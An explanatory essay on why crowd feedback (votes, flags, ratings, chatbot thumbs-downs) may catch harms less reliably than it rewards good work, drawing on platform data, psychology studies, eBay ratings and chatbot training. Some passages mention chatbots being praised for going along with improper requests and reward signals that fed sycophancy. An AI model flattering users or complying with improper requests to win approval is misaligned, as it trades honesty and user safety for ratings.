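# Why collective feedback systems may penalize harms less reliably than they reward goods

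## What crowd feedback is and what it means to handle harm badly

Crowd feedback is the practice of asking many people to judge items and using their judgments to decide what others see, or what a system does next. Forums, shops, video sites and developers of AI chatbots rely on it. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on safety at internet platforms, describes its core as combining many individual inputs into one numerical score, so that a platform can leave ranking to its users.

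A vote is a one-click mark for or against an item, such as an upvote or a thumbs-down. A rating places the item on a scale, usually of stars. A flag is a report that an item breaks a rule or does harm, and it usually goes to someone who decides what to do about it. Upvotes, hearts and "helpful" clicks are positive signals, while downvotes, flags and "not helpful" clicks are negative. The aggregation rule is the procedure that combines many people's feedback into one score or decision.

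One claim about these systems is that crowds identify good contributions fairly well but harmful ones poorly. "Poorly" here means inaccurately, and punishing too harshly is a separate problem.

### From reader to penalty

Suppose a forum comment calls the voters of some party vermin, and a chatbot answers a programming question with a command that deletes every user account when the asker wanted to delete only the inactive ones. The second case is an example that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, of the faults they planted in chatbot answers. Before either item is penalised, a reader has to notice the fault, decide to react and pick a mark, and then the system has to combine the marks and act on them. A negative signal can go wrong at any of these steps.

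Readers can easily notice the harm in the comment because the insult is explicit. The harm in the chatbot's answer is harder to notice because usually only one person reads it, and that person asked because they did not know. Harmful items are also a small share of what people see. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that about 1 in 10,000 views on Snapchat in late 2025 showed something that broke the company's rules. At that rate, somebody who looked at 100 items a day would see three or four violations a year. Yet in a survey of 4,443 UK adults commissioned by Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, 77% of internet users said they had come across hateful content in the past year, and 58% said they saw it weekly. The figures cover different services, and what a reader finds hateful need not break a company's rules. Still, harmful content can reach most people even if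 it makes up a small share of views.

Most people who notice harmful content online do not report it. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) cites an earlier Ofcom finding that only 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful thing they came across. Among 11- to 17-year-olds, 12% used a reporting tool, according to the Lisbon Council, a think tank citing Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026). One reason is that users of a large platform expect somebody else to step in. Another is clumsy design, which the RMIT Digital Ethnography Research Centre blamed after going through the reporting pages of 28 platforms popular in Australia.

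The people who do report may also differ from those who stay silent. In *Bystanders and Reporters*, Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 699 people who had reported content to REspect!, an independent German portal, and found them more educated, far more politically active and much more left-leaning than the public. People who go to an outside portal are a select group, so the same may not be true of everyone who clicks "report" on Facebook.

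Chatbot conversations show a different pattern, which counts against any simple rule that people hold back their complaints. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the opening one in about a hundred real conversations and found that complaints were frequent and praise was rare. This makes sense because a user who writes "that's wrong, try again" may get a better answer a few seconds later, but gets nothing for writing "thanks, perfect".

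Users who object to a post have to express their objection through whatever buttons the site offers. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, called this a "narrow vocabulary of complaint". On Vine, a short-video service that has since closed, users could report a post with one click but could not give a reason. YouTube had menus and submenus, but neither site let users mark something as troubling but worth keeping. The paper opens with a still of two men kissing from the British soap *EastEnders*. Several Facebook users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook took it down, then restored it and apologised.

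A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is just as compressed. The user may have spotted an error, disliked the tone, or wanted something the chatbot was right to refuse. *WildReward* (2026), which built training data from real conversations, had to correct about 572 cases in which users had reacted badly to a proper refusal. That is a small number in a final dataset of about 186,000 examples, and Liu and colleagues likewise found that refusals made up less than 3% of the responses they sampled. A more common difficulty is that a complaint can be fair but apply to only one person, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model sort complaints from real conversations, it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everybody who asks the same question.

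Positive marks go wrong here too: Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with improper requests.

The forum then combines the votes into a score. Suppose it subtracts downvotes from upvotes. A comment with 9 upvotes and no downvotes scores 9, and so does a comment with 109 upvotes and 100 downvotes, although the second has divided its readers almost evenly. If the forum used the share of upvotes instead, the comments would score 100% and 52%. Community Notes, the system on X for adding context to posts, uses a more elaborate rule based on agreement between people who usually disagree. People can try to game any rule, and the Integrity Institute lists spamming praise for one's own product and disparaging a competitor's among the common tactics.

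A low score pushes the comment down the page or hides it. Flags go to automated tools and human reviewers, who may remove the post or ban the account, as *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) describes. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, reported that on its own small support forum in 2025, users flagged 2,216 items, software flagged another 1,648, and 1,507 posts were deleted. A correct flag can still result in no action. After new child-safety duties took effect in Britain, the share of young people's reports that led to the content being removed fell from 41% to 27%, while the share answered with a promise to look into it rose from 13% to 27%, according to the Lisbon Council's chart of Ofcom's data.

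For the chatbot the consequence is less direct. Nobody deletes the bad answer, but the developer uses the marks to change how the model answers everybody later. In this human feedback training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. People cannot rate the millions of answers that training needs, so developers usually train a reward model, a second model that learns from a limited set of human ratings to predict how people would score a new answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely.

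In the classic version, the raters are paid annotators with written guidelines. Ordinary users' clicks can also serve as feedback, but a missing click is hard to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's answer would get a heart from the user. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one. Every other message in the training data counted as a negative example, so a dangerous answer and a dull but correct one had the same label. The reward model also learned to give lower scores to some valid refusals.

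### How to tell whether a negative mark is any good

Reliability is the extent to which different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same item the same label. Raw agreement overstates reliability when harm is rare. Two raters who each call 10% of comments harmful at random will agree on 82% of comments by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters who also each call 10% of comments harmful agree on 91% of them, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When two members of Liu's team labelled the same conversations, kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for which of six labels it deserved.

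Validity is how well a mark tracks the quality or harm it is supposed to measure. Raters can agree and still be wrong, like the Facebook users who flagged the kiss. Testing validity requires an outside standard of what is harmful, which is hard to find for real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether a revised answer had fixed a given fault, then checked the judge by hand. Kappa was 0.81 on faults they had planted themselves, but only 0.24 on real users' complaints.

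The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that get flagged, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. An experiment by Enock and colleagues illustrates how these measures interact. They showed 316 Americans a feed of invented comments about Democrats or Republicans, 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical, and asked them to flag any they found offensive and would normally want to report. Participants flagged 47.1% of the abusive comments and 1.3% of the critical ones.

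The crowd in the experiment was cautious and fairly precise. With equal numbers of abusive and mildly critical comments, about 97% of its flags landed on abuse. But abuse makes up less than half of an ordinary comment section. If 1 comment in 100 were abusive and the other 99 were mild criticism, the same readers would flag about 47 abusive comments and about 129 harmless ones in every 10,000. Precision would fall to 27% because there would be many more harmless comments to flag by mistake, even though the readers' judgment was no worse.

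The aggregation rule can correct much of this or make it worse. The table compares a site that acts on any flag with a site that waits for two, using the same two rates and assuming that five people read each comment and decide independently whether to flag it.

| Rule | Abuse caught (recall) | Criticism wrongly caught | Precision if 1 comment in 100 is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 47% | 1.3% | 27% |
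| Any one of five readers | 96% | 6.3% | 13% |
| At least two of five | 77% | 0.2% | 83% |

Waiting for a second flag does better on both measures than relying on one reader, but this assumes the five readers judge independently. If they share a party, or can see who has already flagged, their mistakes will coincide and the second flag will add much less. Enock's participants did flag somewhat more when the comment attacked their own side. They were also paid and had just read instructions about flagging, so recall in daily life is probably well below 47%.

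Figures from a working platform are harder to interpret. Snapchat's users filed 22.1 million reports in the second half of 2025, and Snap took 6.86 million enforcement actions in response, or about 31 per 100 reports. The rate was 51 per 100 for sexual content and less than 1 per 100 for false information. These rates only roughly approximate precision, because several people may report the same post and the measure of whether a report was correct is Snap's own decision, made in a median time of about one minute. Even so, 31% is far higher than the precision of under 0.5% that the experiment's error rate would give at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Presumably, most of what people see on Snapchat is nothing like political criticism, and they are seldom tempted to report it.

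The accuracy of feedback is also distinct from its strength. A downvote may hurt its target more than an upvote pleases and still be a less accurate measurement. For example, Han and colleagues studied whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the thumbs-down measure on the first day was associated with 7% lower odds of staying, while the same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 8% higher odds for hearts. A thumbs-down therefore helps predict whether a user will leave, but it doesn't establish that the answer was false or dangerous, because a user can also leave in annoyance over a correct answer.

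### Five questions and three views

"Crowds handle harm badly" therefore bundles together several claims that could come apart. Five questions separate them:

1. Do raters agree less about bad items than about good ones?
2. Are their negative marks less accurate, judged against some outside standard?
3. Do people withhold negative marks they could have given?
4. Do loyalty and earlier votes sway negative marks more easily than positive ones?
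5. Do negative marks do less to improve what people, or AI models, produce afterwards?

A crowd could be right nearly every time it complains and still complain so rarely that it misses most harm.

The first of three competing views is that negative votes carry less information than positive ones on any site. It predicts a yes to the questions on agreement and accuracy, and fits most easily with a yes to the other three. The second view is that crowds spot bad work better than good work. It predicts a no to both questions, with raters agreeing on what is clearly bad and disagreeing about what is excellent, but makes no prediction about whether people bother to click.

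The remaining view is that the design of the system creates the difference. If so, the gap should differ between systems. It should shrink, grow or reverse if the same people judge the same items but the system changes the effort of complaining, the reasons people can choose from, the visibility of earlier votes or the aggregation rule. Flags are scarce on social platforms and complaints to chatbots are abundant, which seems to support this view, but only weakly, because the people and the items differ as well as the design.

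## The view that negative votes carry less information

On this view, a downvote is a worse measurement than an upvote wherever people cast it, and better software can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Part of the case comes from psychology research that was not about votes. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017) argue in *Why good is more alike than bad* that good things resemble one another more than bad things do.

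### Many ways to be bad

Chicago Booth's *Why Negative News Sticks in Our Minds* illustrates the idea with room temperature. Most people are comfortable between about 18 and 30°C, and outside that range a room can be too cold or too hot. Alves (2016), in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*, argues that most qualities have one good range in the middle and a bad range on each side. Two good things must therefore be similar on a given quality, while two bad ones may be at opposite extremes. A single fault can also spoil something. For example, a place with plenty of oxygen and water is unlivable if it is far too cold.

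If a good programming answer has to be correct, safe, relevant, clear and up to date, there is one way to meet all five criteria and 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to miss at least one. A reader who trusts an upvote therefore knows that the answer meets every criterion, while a reader who trusts a downvote can rule out only one of the 32 combinations and still doesn't know whether the code is dangerous or just badly explained. If each criterion could fail in two directions, as room temperature can be too hot or too cold, there would be 3⁵ − 1 = 242 ways to fail.

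This argument is good for diagnosis but weaker for detection, because a downvote can correctly signal a fault without identifying it. The base rate also matters. If answers meet each of five criteria 95% of the time, independently, about 77% of them meet all five. An upvote then mostly confirms what one would have guessed, so a downvote carries more information.

The evidence that good things are more alike is fairly solid for words. Koch, Alves and colleagues (2016), in *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*, asked people to arrange items on a screen with similar ones close together, and people consistently placed the positive items closer together than the negative ones. Positive words also appeared together more often on web pages and in books, so the result doesn't rest only on people's impressions. The evidence is less clear for everyday feelings. Weitzel and Unkelbach (2025), in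 *An Experience-Sampling Study on the Frequency and Diversity*, collected 9,413 reports from 453 people, and the evidence that negative feelings were more varied depended on the method of analysis.

The pattern can also reverse. For a memory experiment with 74 students, Alves and his colleagues prepared one list in which the negative words were unusually alike (war, bombs, death) and the positive ones were varied. Students who got this list wrongly "recognised" 29% of the negative words that were not among those they had just studied, and 21% of the positive ones. With a more natural selection of words, the figures were 13% and 34%. The errors therefore depend on how alike the items are, and negative items only tend to be more varied. On a forum where nearly all the bad posts are casino spam, a downvote might well be more specific than an upvote.

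Jablonska, Falkowski and Mackiewicz (2022), in *Is good more alike than bad?*, found what looks like the opposite. In their first experiment, 42 people rated fictitious politicians, some on similarity to an ideal politician and the rest on similarity to a bad one. Those who had the ideal in mind rated the very good candidate clearly above the good one, but gave the bad and very bad candidates about the same score. Those who had a bad politician in mind did not clearly separate good from very good or bad from very bad. Two further experiments also found finer distinctions among the good candidates than among the bad ones. I think the findings are compatible if bad candidates differ in kind but all get the bottom grade. Downvotes from a crowd that grades this way would give little indication of how bad an item is.

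### Mixed motives and saved effort

People also cast downvotes for mixed reasons, as they do when they give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down. On a forum, someone may downvote a competing answer so that their own ranks higher. Adding voters would average out irrelevant motives if they varied at random, but not a dislike that most of the crowd shares.

Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2021), in *Are Review Helpfulness Score and Review Unhelpfulness Score Two Sides*, cite a survey in which readers explained what made a review unhelpful. Lack of information was among the most common reasons, but readers also objected to overly emotional writing and irrelevant comments. Upvotes have mixed motives too. Skeet (2009), in *reasons for voting on questions and answers*, described how readers of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, cast "sympathy" upvotes for a mediocre answer because they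 think it doesn't deserve its negative score. The argument therefore holds only if the motives for downvotes are more mixed than those for upvotes.

Yu, Gutt and Khern-am-nuai (2024) argue in *Review Helpfulness Scores vs. Review Unhelpfulness Scores* that effort also discourages negative votes. When a reader facing hundreds of restaurant reviews marks the good ones, that already separates them from the rest. Marking the bad ones is extra work, and less pleasant. Votes on the site they studied are also private, so readers don't have to justify their choices. Yu and colleagues therefore expected unhelpful votes to be rare and to have different causes from helpful votes.

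If this view is right, most people who read a bad review don't vote on it, so it is hard to distinguish from a review that few people have read. The few who click "not helpful" may have an unusual reason for doing so. The argument is weaker where complaining has an immediate benefit, as when a chatbot user asks for a better answer.

### What 157,285 restaurant reviews showed

Yu and colleagues tested their expectations on a large restaurant review site in Asia. They counted the votes that 157,285 reviews from 2016 each received within 30 days. Because widely read reviews attract more votes of either kind, they used the site's reading logs to adjust for readership. The average review got 5.98 helpful votes and 0.02 unhelpful ones, a ratio of about 300 to 1.

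They then estimated how each feature of a review was related to each kind of vote, holding the other features constant. Reviews got more helpful votes when they were longer, had more photos, or were written in calmer, more readable prose. Reviews about food, drink or service also got more helpful votes than reviews about the premises. None of these features significantly predicted unhelpful votes.

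The star rating did predict unhelpful votes. By the study's estimates, a one-star review drew about 2.4 times as many as an otherwise similar four-star review. Widely read reviews also drew more unhelpful votes, and those by experienced reviewers drew fewer.

Yu and colleagues followed 2,033 people who both voted and wrote reviews. When the share of unhelpful votes on a person's own reviews was 10 percentage points higher, that person cast about 16% more unhelpful votes the following month. The researchers also matched people who had received unhelpful votes with similar people who had received no votes. The recipients cast 0.40 more unhelpful votes on average, a large difference given that the monthly average among the 2,033 was 0.24.

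The site hides voters' names, so people could not knowingly retaliate against a particular critic. Instead, receiving negative votes seems to have led them to give negative votes to other reviewers, although a third factor, such as a taste for controversial restaurants, could produce the same pattern. People also don't react this way everywhere. Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, reports that downvoted users tended to post more and soften their tone.

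Yu and colleagues say that people did not pass on praise in the same way, but their figures show a small effect. Over the whole study period, recipients of helpful votes cast 5.36 more helpful votes than their matches. This difference was statistically significant, although the difference in any single month was not. Since the monthly average was about 100 helpful votes, the effect was proportionally much smaller than for unhelpful votes.

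The voters also differed. In the full data, 22,865 users cast only helpful votes, 2,857 cast only unhelpful votes and 1,491 cast both. Before their first vote of 2016, the purely negative voters had written an average of 4.7 reviews, compared with 7.0 for the purely positive voters and 55.4 for the mixed group. The purely negative voters had also attached fewer photos than the purely positive ones, but their reviews were as long. Yu and colleagues describe unhelpful voters as much less engaged with the site. That is true of the purely negative voters, but about a third of those who cast any unhelpful votes were in the mixed group, which was the most active.

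### Are the unhelpful votes just noise?

Reviews averaged 0.02 unhelpful votes each, or about 3,000 in total, compared with about 940,000 helpful votes. With so few unhelpful votes, a real relationship could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The table converts the study's coefficients into percentages and adds 95% ranges based on its standard errors. The last column shows the change expected if unhelpful votes responded in exactly the opposite way to helpful ones.

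| Change in the review | Helpful votes | Unhelpful votes | 95% range for unhelpful votes | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | +14% | +7% | −1% to +15% | −12% |
| Twice as many photos | +26% | +8% | −1% to +17% | −21% |
| One point more emotional intensity | −8% | +9% | −14% to +40% | +8% |
| One more year of schooling needed to read it | −1.2% | +0.6% | −1.0% to +2.2% | +1.2% |

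For review length and photos, the data are good enough to rule out a pattern in unhelpful votes that is the exact opposite of the pattern in helpful votes. Long reviews with photos may even have drawn slightly more unhelpful votes than short ones without, perhaps because people notice them more. But for emotional intensity and reading difficulty, an exactly opposite pattern fits the data about as well as no relationship. Yu and colleagues tried rebalancing the sample by dropping reviews with helpful votes and by duplicating those with unhelpful votes, but neither method adds new votes.

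They also report that every coefficient differs significantly between the two kinds of vote. This is hard to reconcile with the coefficients for sentiment (how positive the wording is), which are −0.034 (standard error 0.059) and 0.011 (standard error 0.166).

A bigger problem is that length and photos are odd tests of whether an "unhelpful" vote is justified. If a restaurant owner posted a long fake review with ten photos, a reader's correct "unhelpful" vote would look like noise in this analysis. Taste also affects votes, since a reader who loved the restaurant may find a one-star review useless for reasons that have little to do with how well it is written. Agreement between raters is a more direct test of reliability than a correlation with photo counts, and the technology forum Slashdot has data on it.

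The helpful votes are also open to doubt. The average review had 6.3 recorded reads and almost as many helpful votes. Either nearly everyone who opened a review voted it helpful, or many people voted without opening it, and neither suggests careful judgment. In reviews from June 2016, Khern-am-nuai and Yu found that a small group of users cast most of the helpful votes, while unhelpful votes came more evenly from different users. Some of the apparent quality of helpful votes could therefore reflect the habits of a few enthusiasts.

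The June data support the sceptics on one point. Of the 14,515 reviews with at least one vote, 14,503 had helpful votes and 462 had unhelpful ones, so 450 had both and only 12 had unhelpful votes alone. A manager who used single unhelpful votes to find worthless reviews on this site would therefore mostly find disputed ones.

### The reasons programmers give

Programming questions are less a matter of taste than restaurant reviews. When Stack Overflow surveyed its downvoters, they mostly cited lack of research or lack of clarity. These are features of the post itself, and Yu and colleagues mostly failed to find such features behind unhelpful votes on restaurant reviews. If the respondents described their motives correctly, the survey is evidence that downvotes are informative on at least some sites.

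I would not give the survey too much weight, because people seldom admit to spite or rivalry. Some respondents may also have repeated the site's official reasons, since the hint text on the downvote button for questions lists poor research and lack of clarity. A badly researched question can waste readers' time without being dangerous, so downvotes could be a poor measure of harm even if they measure effort decently.

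*Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow* (2022) has some evidence on that gap. The researchers counted the downvotes that 313 posts received after commenters accused them of violating human values, a broad category that included bad experiences for the users of an app or website. Only 74 posts (24%) received any, and 46 of those received just one. In one case, a commenter complained that an accepted answer would lock up the user's browser while it waited for data, and three downvotes followed.

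An accusation doesn't prove harm, and the accuser may have downvoted the post before writing the comment. Whether 24% is high or low also depends on how often similar posts get downvotes without an accusation. Even so, on about three-quarters of these posts, somebody publicly explained a possible problem and no downvote followed.

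## The view that crowds spot bad work better than good work

The argument that crowds spot bad work better than good work is that rejecting something takes less checking than praising it. A reader who finds one dangerous command in a programming answer can reject it immediately, but has to check every criterion, from correctness to being up to date, before calling an answer excellent. People who hold this view accept that bad things vary more than good ones, but argue that a crowd can reject something without agreeing on why.

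### One fault is enough

Suppose an answer fails one of the five criteria, and each of ten raters checks two criteria at random. Four of the ten possible pairs include the failed criterion, so each rater has a 40% chance of finding the fault. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one rater finds it is about 99.4%.

Whether that helps depends on the aggregation rule. If the rule rejects an answer only when more than half of the raters object, the faulty answer passes 83% of the time, because on average six of the ten raters see nothing wrong. Adding raters makes the result worse. With 100 raters, somebody will almost certainly find the fault, but the majority will pass the answer about 98% of the time. Ranking answers by their number of objections works much better, since the faulty answer gets about four objections from ten raters and a sound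 one gets none.

A single objection is also more informative than a single approval here. If half of all answers are sound, half have one fault, and raters never imagine faults, an objection proves that the answer has a fault. An approval from a rater who checked just two criteria lowers the chance of a fault only from 50% to 37.5%. The argument that upvotes carry more information relies on readers checking everything before they vote, which hurried readers don't do.

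Raters sometimes object to sound answers, but requiring two objections before rejecting an answer reduces these mistakes, as it does with flags. If each of the ten raters wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, this rule rejects 9% of the sound answers and still catches 95% of the faulty ones.

### The bag of lemons

Klein and Ana Cristina Bicharra Garcia tested negative voting in *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons* (2015). They wanted an efficient way to sort the many suggestions that organisations collect online. Past and current members of a university research lab judged 48 proposals for making the lab more productive. An expert committee had already assessed the proposals, and at least three of its members considered 19 of them good or excellent.

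The participants worked in three demographically matched groups of about 20. One group rated every proposal from 1 to 5. The second distributed ten "stars" among the proposals most likely to be excellent, and the third distributed ten "lemons" among those least likely to be. People could put several stars or lemons on one proposal if they felt sure about it. All three groups had a financial incentive to match the experts.

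Klein and Garcia measured accuracy by the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve is drawn by ranking the proposals by the crowd's votes and moving a cut-off down the ranking. At each step, it plots the share of good proposals above the cut-off against the share of other proposals above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen good proposal ranks above a randomly chosen other proposal, with ties counting as half. The 19 good proposals and 29 others form 551 such pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

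| Task | Area under the curve | Equivalent number of pairs in the right order | Average minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lemons for the worst | 0.89 | 490 | 24 |
| A rating for every proposal | 0.74 | 408 | 75 |
| Ten stars for the best | 0.62 | 342 | 25 |

All the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. The lemon group was more accurate than the rating group in a third of the time, and the star group was much less accurate than the lemon group in about the same time. Klein explains this with the one-fault argument. A lab member may have a good sense of a proposal's benefits but no idea what it would cost. That person only needs to find the proposal clearly deficient on something they can judge to give it a lemon. The limited supply of votes also lets people skip proposals they can't assess.

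The star group may have been better at its task than 0.62 suggests. If its members had put all their stars on five proposals, all of them good, that would be a good result for anyone looking for winners. The area would still be only 0.63, because the other 14 good proposals would tie with the 29 weaker ones at zero. The area measures how well votes separate all the good proposals from all the rest, which stars concentrated on a few favourites can't do. Concentrated voting could therefore explain some of the gap between stars and lemons, but the lemon group's 0.89 is impressive on its own.

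Later work supports lemon voting, with some complications. Lykourentzou, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *When crowds give you lemons*, combined it with a display that showed voters a wider variety of ideas. In a real-world comparison, this was more accurate and took less time than two other filtering methods. It cut the pool of ideas in half and kept 94% of the top ones, whereas discarding half at random would keep about 50%. The varied display may explain some of this improvement. Lukumon and Klein (2023), in *Crowd-sourced idea filtering with Bag of Lemons*, ran experiments with 850 people and found that accuracy depended on how many tokens each person could give out.

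Software shows a similar pattern, so the explanation may lie partly in the task, not only in human psychology. *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* covers 4,191 ideas from 21 contests. None of the published models it tested could reproduce the experts' choice of the best ideas, but a simple statistical model could discard 44% of the ideas while losing only 14% of the good ones. Discarding ideas is more forgiving than naming the winner, though, because a filter can misjudge many mediocre ideas and still keep the best one.

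### Reviewers of research papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, studied NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its reviewers are experts, so they are a crowd only in a loose sense. The study compared the scores reviewers gave papers in 2014 with how often those papers had been cited seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

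"Good" seems too strong for a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the citation measure. The most cited rejected paper also had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers presumably covered a narrower range of scores, which would lower their correlation even if reviewers judged them as well as they judged the rejected papers.

The conference repeated its consistency test in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers 882 papers that each went to two independent committees. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time.

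Rejections look more consistent only because there were more of them, so the two figures are not strong evidence that reviewers recognise bad work more reliably. The committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, the figures would have been 77.3% and 22.7%. The actual figures were both about 35% lower.

One committee chose 29 papers to highlight with a talk or a "spotlight", the other chose 25, and they agreed on three. Their rate of disagreement was 8% lower than chance would produce, compared with 35% lower for ordinary acceptance. Reviewers could roughly separate acceptable papers from the rest but could hardly agree on the outstanding ones. This may be partly because the organisers also chose highlights for their broad appeal. The result supports the claim that excellence is hard to identify, but doesn't establish that the worst papers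 are easy to spot.

### False headlines and the power of bad things

News is closer to what social platforms have to moderate. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. People rated true news as much more accurate, by 1.12 standard deviations. They also judged false news with less error. Its average rating was 0.32 standard deviations closer to the bottom of the scale than the average rating of true news was to the top.

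People can make slightly fewer errors on false news than on true news because they distrust news in general, even if they are no better at recognising false items. Somebody who called every headline false would make no errors on false news and be wrong about all the true news. Pfänder and Altay therefore call the difference a skepticism bias. Participants were also considerably more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other political side, but their ability to tell true from false did not change significantly.

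The result also depends on which headlines researchers choose. In most of the studies, the false news came from fact-checking sites, where somebody had already picked it out as worth checking. For three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically from media outlets and had people rate them soon after publication. Participants in those studies were less able to tell true from false and erred towards believing too much. Users of a live platform are closer to this second situation, because nobody has sorted the posts for them.

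The negativity effect, the tendency of bad things to affect people more than comparable good things, may also support this view. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) collects examples from across psychology. For instance, people are more upset about losing $50 than they are happy about gaining $50, and a bad day tends to lower well-being the next day, while a good day has no noticeable effect.

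Baumeister and colleagues define strength as causal impact, so most of their evidence concerns how strongly people react, not how accurately they judge. But they also report that people process bad information more thoroughly than good, which could support the view that crowds spot bad work better, because thorough processing should make faults easier to find.

In their evolutionary explanation, an animal that ignores a danger even once may die, while one that misses an opportunity usually loses little. If people evolved under that pressure, they should react to many things that turn out to be harmless. A crowd of such people might catch a larger share of the harm, but it would also flag more harmless posts, which could make its flags less precise.

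### From weak ideas to harmful posts

The lemon experiment is still the most direct evidence that negative votes can work better than positive ones, but it involved only one lab, one set of 48 proposals and about 20 people per group. Its conditions were also unusually good. Participants had a financial reason to be accurate, and they couldn't see one another's ratings, so they had no earlier votes to follow and little reason to fear retaliation.

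The raters also had a quota of ten lemons each, so twenty of them would cast about 200 negative votes, or four per proposal, whereas most of the restaurant reviews that Yu and colleagues studied got no negative votes. The quota makes people report faults they might otherwise notice but not mention. However, on a forum where only one post in a hundred is harmful, people who had to hand out ten lemons would give most of them to harmless posts.

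People may also grow unwilling to keep giving "lemons" to the ideas they think are worst. Wagenknecht (2018), in *Organizational Online Participation*, compared rating methods among 141 participants at a German research organisation. The participants found lemons more frustrating than five-point ratings or up and down votes. *When Life Gives You Lemons* reports that the method also made users more active, so an employer might accept the frustration, but a site that relies on volunteers could lose its voters.

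Klein adds that the one-fault argument holds only if, for every criterion, the crowd includes some people who can judge it. The lab members met this condition because they knew their own lab. If nobody in the crowd can recognise a security hole in a piece of code, the crowd won't find it, however many people look. One fault is also not always a good reason to reject something. In its 2014 instructions, which Cortes and Lawrence reproduce, NeurIPS told reviewers that a paper with some flaw might still open up a new direction of research.

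Above all, the participants were looking for weak ideas, which are not necessarily harmful. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment allows a rough comparison, because reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical problems such as discrimination or violations of privacy. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. A flag only requested an ethics review, and the organisers blamed the low overlap on uncertainty about what to flag. Even so, the committees agreed much less about ethical concerns than about which papers to accept or reject. Cohen's kappa is about 0.11 for the ethics flags if all 882 papers are counted, compared with 0.34 for the accept or reject decisions.

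## The view that system design causes the difference

People who hold the design view argue that negative signals fail because giving them has drawbacks for the giver and because of how the system handles them afterwards. The lab members who handed out lemons had little to fear from the people whose proposals they marked down, but complaining is riskier on many sites.

### What a complaint costs

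Suppose a buyer receives a broken camera and considers warning others. Every later customer would benefit from the warning, including those who never write one, but only the buyer would spend the time and take the risk. Economists call such a shared benefit a public good, and purely self-interested people would supply too little of it.

Many people complain anyway. In *Engineering cooperation*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels treat a bad review as a form of altruistic punishment, which means penalising a cheat at one's own expense. Laboratory research suggests that such punishment helps groups cooperate, but works less well when the cheat can punish back.

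Praise is a public good too, but the person who receives it may return it, whereas a complaint may provoke another complaint. Reciprocity can therefore produce too many positive marks and too few negative ones.

### Retaliation on eBay

Until 2007, the buyer and the seller in each eBay deal could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and the site published every rating immediately. A trader's score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. It combined the ratings a trader received as a buyer and as a seller, so a seller who retaliated with a negative rating could hurt a buyer who later wanted to sell something.

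Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007, and advised eBay on its redesign. About 70% of buyers and sellers left feedback. If they had decided independently, both sides would have left it in 49% of deals (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%. Some of this reciprocity helped to get good deals on record, because sellers often told happy buyers that they had left praise or would return it.

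After bad deals, sellers usually waited for the buyer to rate first. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left negative feedback did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one.

On eBay, the correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings of each other was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. This gap suggests that sellers retaliated, because the order shouldn't matter if both sides were only reacting to a bad deal. Sellers also had a practical reason to retaliate. eBay removed ratings that both sides agreed to withdraw, so a seller who left a negative rating could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same.

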